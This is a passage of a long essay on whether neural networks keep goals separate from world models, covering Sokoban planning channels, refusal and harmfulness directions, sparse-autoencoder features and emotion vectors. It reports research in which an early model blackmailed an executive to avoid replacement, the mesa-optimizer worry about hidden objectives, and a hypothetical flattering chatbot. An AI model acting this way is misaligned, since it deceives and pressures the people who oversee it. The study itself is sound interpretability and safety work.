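Later work supports this second explanation, at least for the player's direction. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan without probes. The network's hidden state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and many of them correspond to one direction of movement. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. Editing the channels for the player's movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared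 with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Some of the remaining failures happened while the player was pushing a box, because the box channels then determine the player's movement. The old probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

This result makes it risky to conclude from a failed edit that a network has a separate forecast, because the edit may have targeted the wrong numbers.

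The two groups' results on steering the player also conflict less than they appear to. Bush and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time on simple levels by marking every square of the short path "never" at every move. When they left this marking out of the edit, success fell sharply for the player's path and much less for the box's route.

### Where the goal is

Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold routes for the boxes and the player. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous move, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

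The network's knowledge of how boxes move is in its weights. If a number in the "box right" channel is high on one square, the weights raise the number on the next square to the right, where the box would land. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for a box remain, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. These weights apply to every square, so they amount to part of a general model of how pushing works, even though the network wasn't explicitly trained to learn one.

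Another eight channels mostly mark the targets, and some also mark the boxes or the player. So the network stores where things are separately from where they will go, which looks like a step towards splitting the map from the plan.

It's harder to find a state that represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets. The weights that process the picture of the board start a route at each target and each box, and information about the targets also stops routes from running past them. So the network seems to represent a target as a place for a route to end. If we wanted it to push boxes into corners instead, we could rewrite the weights or make it register the corners as targets, which would change its description of the board. There seems to be no single number we could change to give it the new goal while it still registered the targets correctly.

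That edit would count as a split between goal and map. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to it when they strengthened the weights that extend routes. The network had trained on boards of ten by ten squares, including the outer walls, and routes faded out on much larger ones. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let it solve one type of winding level up to 25 squares across, whereas before it had failed beyond 15. This changed how far the network could plan but not where it sent the boxes, so it doesn't show that anyone could change the destination while leaving route-finding alone.

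Even a preference that seems obvious from the network's behaviour may not correspond to a state. The network loses 0.1 reward per move in training and usually takes short routes, but it chooses whichever route it completes first. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that short routes win because their two ends meet sooner. They gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, and it chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

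They compare the numbers in the path channels to action values because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the highest one determines the move. But the numbers don't fall as the cost of a route rises, as accurate action values would. Because of this comparison and the planning process, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The 2024 study found no representation of how good each plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't compare several plans. The later study explains in much more detail how rival routes compete, but it's less clear that the highest number represents value in any sense beyond determining the move.

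### Forecasts, instructions or both

If the "box right" number is high on a square, we could translate this as "the box will go right from here", "push the box right from here", or "going right from here leads to a free target".

There is a strong case that these states work as instructions, because training kept them for the moves they produced, and editing them usually changes the moves. They also seem to meet Ward's requirement that a command can bring about the same outcome in different ways, at least if the outcome is a box on its target. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the network found another way to the same target. A single "box right" number is more like one step in the instructions, and may be only a trigger.

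The states are also forecasts only if something uses them as forecasts. Millikan suggested that a human intention is a single state that guides an action and that the person also relies on when planning other things. Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels that gives some evidence of this dual use in the network.

In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and ruins the level. The network made this mistake in all 200 levels, but it solved most of them when given extra time before moving. The researchers then tested it without the extra time and added, at a single square, the pattern for the player stepping onto the target at the mouth of the corridor on its way in. When they did this in the second layer, the network usually pushed the first box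 aside and solved the level.

The edit concerned a step the player would take later, but it changed what the player did with the box now, much as a man turns down breakfast because he will be on the eight o'clock train. Bush and colleagues suggest that the second layer, or the step after it, detects conflicts between plans. In the second layer, editing only the box's route did no better than a random edit, which suggests that different parts of the plan have different effects at different stages.

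A simpler mechanism might produce the same result: a fixed link in the weights by which a planned step onto a square suppresses any plan to leave a box there. The network would then be using the state in a second way, but only to produce another part of the same solution. The man, by contrast, can use his intention for things that have nothing to do with trains, such as telling a friend when the house will be empty. The Sokoban network has no such use for its routes, partly because it has only ever had one kind of task.

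Bush and colleagues also ran the network on boards with no player, which were absent from its training. It still formed routes from boxes to targets. Such a route is false as a forecast, because nobody will push the box, and there is nobody to follow it as an instruction. The description "right from here leads to a free target" is still true, though, which favours translating the route as a description of the level's layout. Papineau's recipe would give the same translation, since pushing right has helped only when it led somewhere useful. But the network may not register that the player is missing, in which case the route could still be a forecast, just a mistaken one. In some of these levels, the routes later vanished, and Bush and colleagues can't explain why.

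To separate the forecast from the instruction, we would need an edit that makes the network plan its other moves as if a box were going left while it still pushes the box right. Neither group reports such an edit. For the box routes, every successful edit changed the plan and the behaviour together, as we would expect if one state served as both forecast and instruction. As with intentions, the isolation test is hard to apply here because the forecast and the instruction have the same content.

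### One state with two outputs

The Sokoban networks also output an estimate of future reward, which might use the routes as forecasts. Both groups trained their networks by an actor-critic method, which learns a policy (the actor) and this estimate (the critic). Training compares each result with the critic's estimate. In the maze with cheese on the left and water on the right, an agent that turns each way half the time can expect (9 + 5.4) ÷ 2 = 7.2 at the junction. Turning left is 1.8 better than this and turning right is 1.8 worse, so training makes left turns more likely.

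*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents whose actor and critic are separate networks and agents whose actor and critic share one network with two outputs. The Sokoban networks are of the shared type, so the same internal state is used to choose a move and to predict reward.

Changing one output without changing the other is a poor test for a split when the edit is made to the final shared state, because it shows only that the two outputs use different weights. Suppose that state is just two numbers, *x* and *y*, the preference for pushing right is *x*, and the value estimate is *x* + *y*. Raising *x* by 1 and lowering *y* by 1 increases the preference for pushing right and leaves the value estimate unchanged. Real networks have many more numbers at this point, and each output is a weighted sum of them, so an edit like this nearly always exists.

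Editing the routes would be more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues think it likely that the critic counts the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, steering a box onto a route six moves longer should also lower the value estimate by roughly 0.6, since each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The route would then be an instruction for the part of the network that chooses moves and a forecast for the critic, much like a pushmi-pullyu state. If the box changed course but the value estimate didn't, the critic would have to be using a separate forecast, and different states would be doing the describing and the directing. Both groups judged their edits by what the player did, so this question is still open.

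*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when the actor and critic are trained as separate networks, they specialise in different kinds of information about the environment. The actor benefits from extra training that encourages it to extract what stays the same across levels.

The maze shows why the actor and critic might need different information. Suppose that in a second maze the cheese is also on the left, but two rooms further on. Turning left at the junction is the best move in both mazes, but it is worth 9 in the first and 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 in the second. The actor can treat the two junctions as the same, but a state it shares with the critic has to distinguish them because their values differ.

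Training the two separately does produce a split. The critic's network has no output that moves the agent, so we could delete it after training without changing what the agent does. But this separates choosing actions from predicting reward, not goals from facts. The critic's estimate still combines what the level is like with what earns reward, as the 9 for turning left did. And nothing in the design prevents the actor's network from containing states like the Sokoban routes, which seem to describe and direct at once.

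During training, the critic does more than describe. The same study found that it influences how the policy changes, leading the agent to collect data that help the critic learn. In a shared network, this influence could also pass through the common state, but here it occurs even though the policy and critic share no state.

### A language model on a grid

Training gives the Sokoban networks one kind of goal, whereas a language model acting as an agent can receive its task in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model agent that had to reach a goal square in a two-dimensional grid with obstacles.

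They first compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones while varying the grid's size, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. The agent did worse on harder grids, but changes that left the difficulty the same had little effect, and it coped with grids that had more than one goal. This makes it less likely that the agent relied on accidental features of the layout. But this comparison can't establish whether the goal is a separate state, as the results on inferring goals from behaviour showed.

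Probes trained on the model's internal activity recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The agent's moves mostly matched what the probes found. The model encodes the map non-linearly, so a simple weighted sum of its activity wouldn't recover it. A more flexible probe can, but it may compute part of the map itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the rest of the model uses the map.

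The state that marks the goal's position in the map could be a plain description, like a person's knowledge of where the station is. To test this, we could tell the agent to stay away from the marked square. If the map and the marked position stayed the same while the agent's route changed, something else must have made that square a destination, and the agent would have separate states for the fact and the goal. We could also edit the marked position. If the agent went to the new place by a route that still avoided the obstacles, the position would be separable from the rest of the map, but it might still be either a belief about where the goal is or the goal itself.

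Arghal and colleagues report decoding the states and comparing them with the agent's moves, but this doesn't show whether changing one half of a state would leave the other intact. In an online comment, Mario Giulianelli, who worked on the study, describes it as a simplified version of the problem of finding an agent's beliefs and values, and asks whether those are good basic terms. Researchers can check every square in a small grid, but he points out that they can't check every situation when an agent could be in a vast number of them.

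One of the study's findings suggests the answer might change from moment to moment. When the model reasons before it moves, its internal activity shifts from cues about the layout towards the choice of the next action. We would expect roughly this from practical inference. But the shift could also occur in a model that never separates facts from goals, if reasoning strengthens the part of a mixed state that produces the next move. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change the goal partway through the reasoning and test whether the model could still use the layout information.

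## Inside language models

Arghal and colleagues decoded a language model's map of a grid, but they didn't edit it to see whether the facts and the goal could change separately. Other researchers have made similar edits to the states involved in refusing harmful requests. A chat model that refuses to help with a burglary has to register something about the request and produce the refusal. One state might do both jobs, as the hen's call does, or each job might have its own state.

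### Harmfulness and refusal

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token passes through a stack of layers. To find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a property, researchers often average the model's activity over examples that have the property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. They call the result a direction and can steer the model by adding it to the activity.

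*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reported that one direction in each chat model studied was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Later work often assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness. If so, a single state would both describe a request as harmful and direct the model to refuse it.

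In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three open chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with seven or eight billion weights. Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's instruction to signal the model's turn. The researchers compared the model's activity at the last token of the instruction with its activity at the last marker. At both points, the model has processed the whole instruction.

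Models mostly refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal usually go together. There are exceptions: Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and models also accept some harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used such exceptions to separate the two properties. They averaged the activity for refused harmful instructions and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions mostly grouped by whether they were harmful. At the last marker, they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in the later layers.

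The researchers then took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and added each to the model's activity on harmless instructions. At the most effective layer in Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction led to refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction did so 100% of the time. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals. The two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But two unrelated directions could still produce the same state later in the model's processing.

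Zhao and colleagues looked for a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions would have opposite effects. After each instruction, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights", the right answer is "No". When they added the harmfulness direction in Qwen2, the model began to answer "Certainly", but when they added the refusal direction, it generally still answered "No".

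The harmfulness state therefore leads to a refusal in one task and to "Certainly" in another. Unlike a state in a chick that only sets off running, it has a second use. How the model uses it depends on the question, much as how someone uses the belief about the umbrella depends on what they want.

The result for the refusal direction is less clear. "No" is the right answer for a harmless request, but Zhao and colleagues also count it as a refusal word. If the refusal direction makes "No" more likely whatever the question is, this could hide a change in how the model classifies the request. They report similar results with other versions of the question, but any version in which "No" means "harmless" has the same problem. Having the model answer "A" or "B" would be better. The problem doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, which did change the answer.

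Even if the two states are distinct, they may not be simply a description and a command. Training presumably kept refusals because the refused requests were harmful, so by Papineau's recipe the refusal state represents the request as harmful. That representation is false when the model refuses the question about options. The model would then have one state that describes and another that both describes and directs. To direct in Ward's sense, however, the refusal state must be able to produce the same outcome through different replies. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which doesn't distinguish a command to decline from a trigger for certain words.

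They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more with the kind of harm than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. We would expect this if the harmfulness direction describes the request and the refusal direction produces much the same reply to every harmful request. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including some where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear, and found distinct refusal directions that grouped roughly by the reason for refusing. Steering with any of them gave the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share and others that affect their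 style. If the refusal state varies with the reason for refusing, it may still partly describe the request.

Zhao and colleagues present their work as proof that harmfulness can be separate from refusal, but not as a full account of how models represent either. They say that the two may be interleaved elsewhere in a model and that larger models may differ.

### Features that register and features that produce

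A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express a model's activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large set. Many features have a recognisable theme, such as hair, which makes them easier to study than the individual numbers that make up the activity.

Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, also measured how features affect what a model writes. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its weights most directly promote. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much more likely a token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In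 my experience,".

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third had the reverse. Features in between scored low on both. Few features overall had high scores on both.

One early feature responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A later feature promotes "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. One of the rare features with high values for both scores responds to "contact" and made the model write "lenses".

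The input score measures whether a feature responds to the same words that it promotes. A feature that responded to mentions of grain and made the model write "run" would be a fair imitation of the hen's call, but its input score would be zero. The hair feature also scores zero, though it must respond to something. The result therefore shows only that features rarely respond to the words they promote, which is compatible with many of them registering and producing at once.

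A better comparison describes a feature's inputs and its effects on output separately. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, did this for 100 Gemma 2 features, using only descriptions that had passed a test of accuracy. The input and output descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For another 23%, the two differed but made sense together. One such feature responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to concern trade wars and bidding wars. The researchers found no clear relation for the remaining 13%.

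The war feature resembles the hen's call in that it responds to one thing and produces another. But a language model first learns to predict text, so the feature may be a prediction that the word "war" is coming. When the model writes, its predictions determine the text. If so, the prediction and the instruction would be as hard to separate as they are in the Sokoban network's routes.

The difference between the two sides affects steering in practice. Arad and colleagues found that discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled how often promoted words appeared in the steered text. On a public benchmark, they report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for sparse autoencoders. The table gives the scores for features from two layers of Gemma 2, where higher is better.

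| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier published result for sparse autoencoders | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the improvement came from repeating the experiment, because their scores were already higher than the published ones before they discarded any features. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable grading model may explain this. Selecting features by output then multiplied their unfiltered scores by about 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other.

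Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether descriptions of features predict the effects of steering with them. They gave another language model a description of a feature and three sets of texts, only one of which came from steering with that feature, and asked it to choose the matching set. Descriptions based on what a feature promotes generally did better on this task than descriptions based on what activates it. The reverse was true for predicting what would activate the feature, and combining the two kinds of description usually worked best on both tasks.

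*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting features by their statistical association with a behaviour doesn't reliably find the best ones for steering. Taufeeque and colleagues' early Sokoban probes had a similar problem.

### States that evaluate

Emotions seem to be good candidates for states that both describe and direct. Fear, for example, registers danger and makes an animal avoid it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, averaged its activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors. These vectors also respond to situations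 that don't mention an emotion. In both versions of one test, a user claims to feel great after taking a painkiller, but the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was a safe 1,000.

The vectors also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, like a chess rating. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the "blissful" vector was active on the words for it, and at −0.74 for the "hostile" vector. Adding the "blissful" vector to those words raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

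The vectors also affected more serious behaviour. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common.

The same vector can register a situation and alter behaviour, but it may do so in two different states. When the user's mood differed from the mood of a suitable reply, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly correlated with their activity just before the reply (0.11). The later activity also predicted the tone of the reply better, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59. The "loving" vector, for instance, rose just before the model replied to users who were angry or frightened. A vector could therefore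 stand for the user's feeling in one place and a planned tone in another.

The preference experiment is ambiguous in a different way. Adding the vectors to the words for an activity could have made the model register the activity as more pleasant or hostile, or it could have made the activity more or less attractive without changing how the model registered it. Either effect would change the model's choices.

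Critics have mainly asked whether such states deserve to be called emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors alter the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) concludes that there isn't yet sufficient evidence that language models have states that function like good or bad feelings. One reason is that models seem to represent their own emotions and those of others in much the same way, so the model may just be representing a character. On this explanation, the "desperate" vector affects blackmail by describing the assistant as a desperate character, and the model writes what such a character would do.

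An evaluation of how well a task is going may be a simpler case. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for one using conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They compared activity in the small model Qwen3-8B just before and just after the player satisfied a rule it had worked out. The resulting direction, which they call the value axis, also distinguished before from after for new rules. It was more active on correct code than on damaged versions, and its activity dropped just before the model abandoned a line of reasoning in a mathematics problem.

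Steering the model towards high value along the axis made it write shorter code comments and reconsider its reasoning less often. It also made the model more likely to predict that its answer would be correct. When the researchers asked instead whether the answer would be incorrect, the same steering made the model say "yes" less often, so the steering wasn't just making it more likely to agree.

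Like an action value, the value axis estimates future success and affects what the agent does next. It seems to concern the model's own progress more than how desirable things are. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list, and the axis became more active once they had picked it. But increasing the axis's activity on a word in the user's list didn't make the model pick that word more often.

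The value axis looks more like a belief than the hen's call does because it has several effects. Someone who believes she is on the right road will keep walking, tell her companions so and stop checking the map. But the same edit changed both what the model reported and whether it reconsidered, so the experiment doesn't show whether one can change without the other. This could be tested by looking for an edit that makes the model report that it is probably wrong but carry on without reconsidering, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues studied mainly one small model, and they acknowledge that their way of finding the axis may have picked up irrelevant patterns.

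### What the methods can miss

Each method can misidentify states that describe and direct at once. Zhao and colleagues found two separable states by comparing two positions in the text, but a third state that both describes and directs could exist between them. The scores for features miss states that respond to one thing and promote another, and are poorly suited to states that no particular words express. By contrast, researchers studying the emotion vectors and the value axis use a single direction throughout the text, so they may count two states encoded along that direction as one.

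A real correlation with an input and a real effect on an output are also not enough to show what a state represents. Suppose researchers found a direction using harmful requests that happened to be longer than the harmless ones. The direction would then correlate with length as well as harm, and adding it would still cause refusals because of the part that correlates with harm. But it would be a mistake to translate it as "long request, refuse". On Papineau's recipe, the content depends on when refusing was useful during training, and refusing long requests was useful only if they were harmful.

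Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered seven open models towards states that models describe as good or bad, and studied their later choices. Steering changed these choices partly through the text the models wrote while steered. But the choices also shifted when unsteered models wrote all the text and the researchers altered only the stored activity that a model uses as it continues. The shift was nearly absent in a model trained only to predict text, and it emerged during training on people's or graders' preferences between answers.

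This suggests that a state can acquire an influence on choice through training. It doesn't show that training kept the state because of that influence, as Millikan would require for the state to direct. The influence could be a side effect of learning to give preferred answers. Researchers could test this by blocking the influence in a trained model and checking whether its answers get worse by the standard used in training.

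## Whether "goal or world model?" is a well-formed question

Some of the states found in networks seem to describe and direct at once, as the Sokoban routes do. Others, such as the state that registers harmful requests, seem to have a narrower function. If training normally produces states that both describe and direct, it may make no sense to ask which of a network's states are its goals and which belong to its world model.

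### The argument that it has no answer

1. Training adjusts a network's weights according to its outputs and doesn't score the states in between.
2. A network can produce good outputs without storing facts and aims separately, so nothing requires it to separate them.
3. Training therefore leaves mostly states that register a condition and produce a suitable response, which are pushmi-pullyu states.
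4. A pushmi-pullyu state is neither a goal as opposed to a belief nor a belief as opposed to a goal. So if most states are like this, asking which ones are the goal has no answer.

The argument builds on Millikan's work, but she wouldn't accept it as a general rule for minds, because she thinks people also have separate beliefs and desires.

Step 4 claims too much, because "both" is a good answer to whether a state describes or directs. The hen's call clearly directs her chicks to come and eat, even though it also describes. But a network made up only of such states would have no part that held only its aims, so nobody could inspect or change its aims separately from its knowledge.

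This matters for a worry Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered networks that learn to search for options that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Training selects only for good performance, so this internal objective could differ from the one the designers had in mind. Suppose an agent learns to run mazes in which the cheese is always on the left. It might learn to seek cheese or to go left, and nobody could tell which until someone moved the cheese.

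In the worst case, such an agent would still navigate skillfully, but to the wrong place. This requires its skill and its objective to be at least partly separate. If they aren't, a researcher searching for a hidden objective is looking for a part that doesn't exist. The agent could still do harm in a new maze, but the researcher would have to predict this from how all its states work together.

### Whether training gives states functions

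Step 3 assumes that training gives states functions, since Millikan's tests apply only to states that have functions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue by analogy with evolution that training keeps weights that help reduce the network's errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce, so a set of weights has the function of helping to reduce those errors.

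Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, grants that the analogy between natural selection and learning is imperfect, because selection acts on populations while learning acts on a single system. But in both cases, feedback on a feature's effects determines whether the feature persists. He gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas produce a certain pattern of activity, which makes the network give a high probability to "panda". Training preserved the connection between this pattern and the output because the pattern correlated with pandas.

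The panda pattern is a plausible pushmi-pullyu state, since it registers a panda and produces the answer "panda". Yet Butlin argues that AlexNet has no goals. Its training supplied the right answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. An agent trained by reinforcement learning affects what it encounters next, and it can learn to do something now because it makes a later reward possible. Butlin thinks only this kind of history gives a system goals. So a network could be full of pushmi-pullyu states and have no goals to ask about.

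Mallory applies Millikan's kind of theory to Word2Vec, a 2013 method for producing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. One version of Word2Vec learns to predict which words occur near a given word. Each word has two lists, one for when it is the given word and one for when it is a possible neighbour. To score a neighbour, the model multiplies the given word's list by the neighbour's list, number by number, and adds up the results. The neighbour's probability is proportional to *e* raised to this score. If "hen" has the given-word list (2, 0), and "egg" and "invoice" have the neighbour lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 2 for "egg" and 0 for "invoice", so the model makes "egg" about 7.4 times as probable as "invoice".

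Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations that describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding for "hen" describes the words that usually appear near "hen", not hens themselves. It most plausibly directs the model's prediction, for example to favour "egg" over "invoice". Mallory also argues that moving from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what they represent, just as adding a waggle to a bee's dance changes the distance it represents.

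If Mallory is right, training can produce pushmi-pullyu states. But engineers often keep the embeddings and discard the part that made the predictions. They might reuse the embeddings in a program that sorts film reviews into good and bad, where the embedding for "dreadful" helps classify a review instead of predicting nearby words. The embeddings still carry the same information about contexts, so in this case people can keep the descriptive half and give it a new use.

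*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that a network's functions come from what people design, deploy or use it to do, rather than from its training. People can give functions to parts they know nothing about. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but the plates contributed to the durability they wanted, so forming plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, if people deploy a chatbot to answer questions, its parts have the function of doing whatever helps it answer, even if training rewarded only predicting the next word.

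This proposal suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at the task they use it for. It fits less well with the worry of Hubinger and colleagues, which is about unintended aims. Suppose that training on users' ratings leaves a chatbot with a state that makes it flatter people, though nobody wants it to. People don't use the chatbot for flattery, so the state would not have the function of producing flattery, and on a functional theory it couldn't direct the chatbot to flatter. A theory based on training history can at least allow for such aims.

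Training doesn't give every pattern a function, though. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that functional theories can assign content only within a system whose parts are already organised to use its states, so they can't explain how representation first arises. A network usually starts training with random weights, before any later layer has been fitted to use an earlier one. Even after training, a pattern that later layers don't use would have no function.

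### Networks without a history

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online forum post by the AI researcher Abram Demski, defends a broader version of the functional theory, in which a thing means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect. The process needn't be biological. A training algorithm optimises a language model, people optimise the algorithm, and evolution optimised people. This is an account of descriptions, since optimising a state to reflect the world differs from optimising it to change the world. Network training does both only indirectly, because it makes a state more accurate only as far as accuracy improves the outputs.

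The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a well-known objection to theories that make content depend on history. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" would talk and act like the original but have no evolutionary or learning history, so these theories imply that his thoughts are about nothing.

If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained Sokoban network, the copy would solve the same puzzles, and every probe and edit would give the same results. But on a historical theory, its routes would neither describe nor direct.

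According to Demski, Papineau replies that the theory is like the claim that water is H₂O. It has to account for the world as it is, and an imaginary liquid that behaves like water doesn't refute the chemistry. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea replies that Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from the results. If nobody trained the accidental Sokoban network further, it would not acquire content this way, because its weights would never change. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

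Demski sees a choice between two ideas of optimisation. The historical idea requires that some process actually optimised the thing. The structural idea requires only that we can predict the thing well by assuming it is optimised, which would include Swampman. But the structural idea would also give meaning to the "1+1=2" that drifting gas must spell out at some moment, somewhere in the universe. Demski finds a reasonable case for both ideas.

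A commenter, James Diacoumis, tried to avoid this result by requiring a producer and a consumer that play the right roles now, whatever their history. Swampman has both, and the gas has neither. He conceded that many consumers might then fit the same process, with no history to select one. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, another forum participant discusses a heart that pumps but has no history, and similarly thinks it would be a mistake to deny that pumping is its function.

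The two Sokoban networks show that step 4 of the argument about goals doesn't follow from facts about functions alone. Whether someone could change a network's aims without disturbing its knowledge depends on its present weights, which are the same in both networks. The same edits would therefore work or fail in both, even though on a historical theory one network would have pushmi-pullyu states and the other would have no contentful states at all.

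### From some states to most

To establish that most of a network's states are undivided, researchers would first need to decide what counts as one state. They could count individual numbers, directions or features. Even a layer with two numbers has infinitely many directions, and the number of features depends partly on the size of the sparse autoencoder researchers train. The emotion vectors make this harder, because the same direction seems to have different functions at different points in a text.

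Next, they would have to find out what each state registers, what it produces, and whether either can change without the other. They couldn't rely on probes for this. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of chance correlations between a model's activity and any given property grows with the model's size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between the internal activity of different models disappeared. A count based on correlations would therefore include many states in large networks that nothing in the network uses.

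Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison of features' input and output descriptions is perhaps the nearest thing to such a count. But a feature's input and output could be separable even if their descriptions match, or inseparable even if the descriptions differ, as with the hen's call. Mallory's analysis doesn't help either. According to Umeå University's announcement of a talk on this work, it begins with Word2Vec because that method is relatively simple and lacks the attention and fine-tuning of later language models.

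If Artiga is right that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu state, we don't need to count how many are. But Artiga's argument also covers the belief about the umbrella, and we can still ask whether that state is a belief or a desire. So a standard loose enough to guarantee that most representations are pushmi-pullyu states doesn't support step 4. A stricter standard, on which a state's descriptive and directive halves can't be separated, would support it, but nobody seems to have counted how many states meet that standard.

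A network may also have an identifiable goal even if most of its states are undivided. Imagine a delivery robot with 1,000 undivided states that control its wheels and one state that only records its destination. If changing that one state sends the robot somewhere else by a sensible route, then that state clearly encodes its goal. Step 4 follows only if the undivided states include the ones that determine which outcome the network pursues.

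### Asking about each use of a state

Even if a state doesn't divide into a goal and a world model, we can ask what each part of the network uses it for. Landau and Keren emphasise that a state's content depends on the later parts of the system that use it, and they recommend tracing how a model's components interact to perform a task. For example, a representation of a Sokoban route might serve as an instruction to the actor and a forecast for the critic.

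The question has an answer more often if we ask it separately for each consumer, meaning each component that uses the state. But nobody has marked the boundaries between a network's consumers, and in a typical language model every later layer can read the same shared activity. Learning that one state is a goal for one component and a fact for another also wouldn't tell us the goal of the network as a whole.

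Another reply is that the separation comes in degrees, as in Danón's account of animals and in the successor representation in reinforcement learning. The question of whether a rise in the ground is a hill or a mountain may have no firm answer in the middle of the range, but it still makes sense. Researchers could measure how much of a network's knowledge survives an edit to its aims. If 90% survived an edit to one aim and 10% survived an edit to another, those figures would be more useful than a verdict of "split" or "not split".

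### Goals that belong to the whole system

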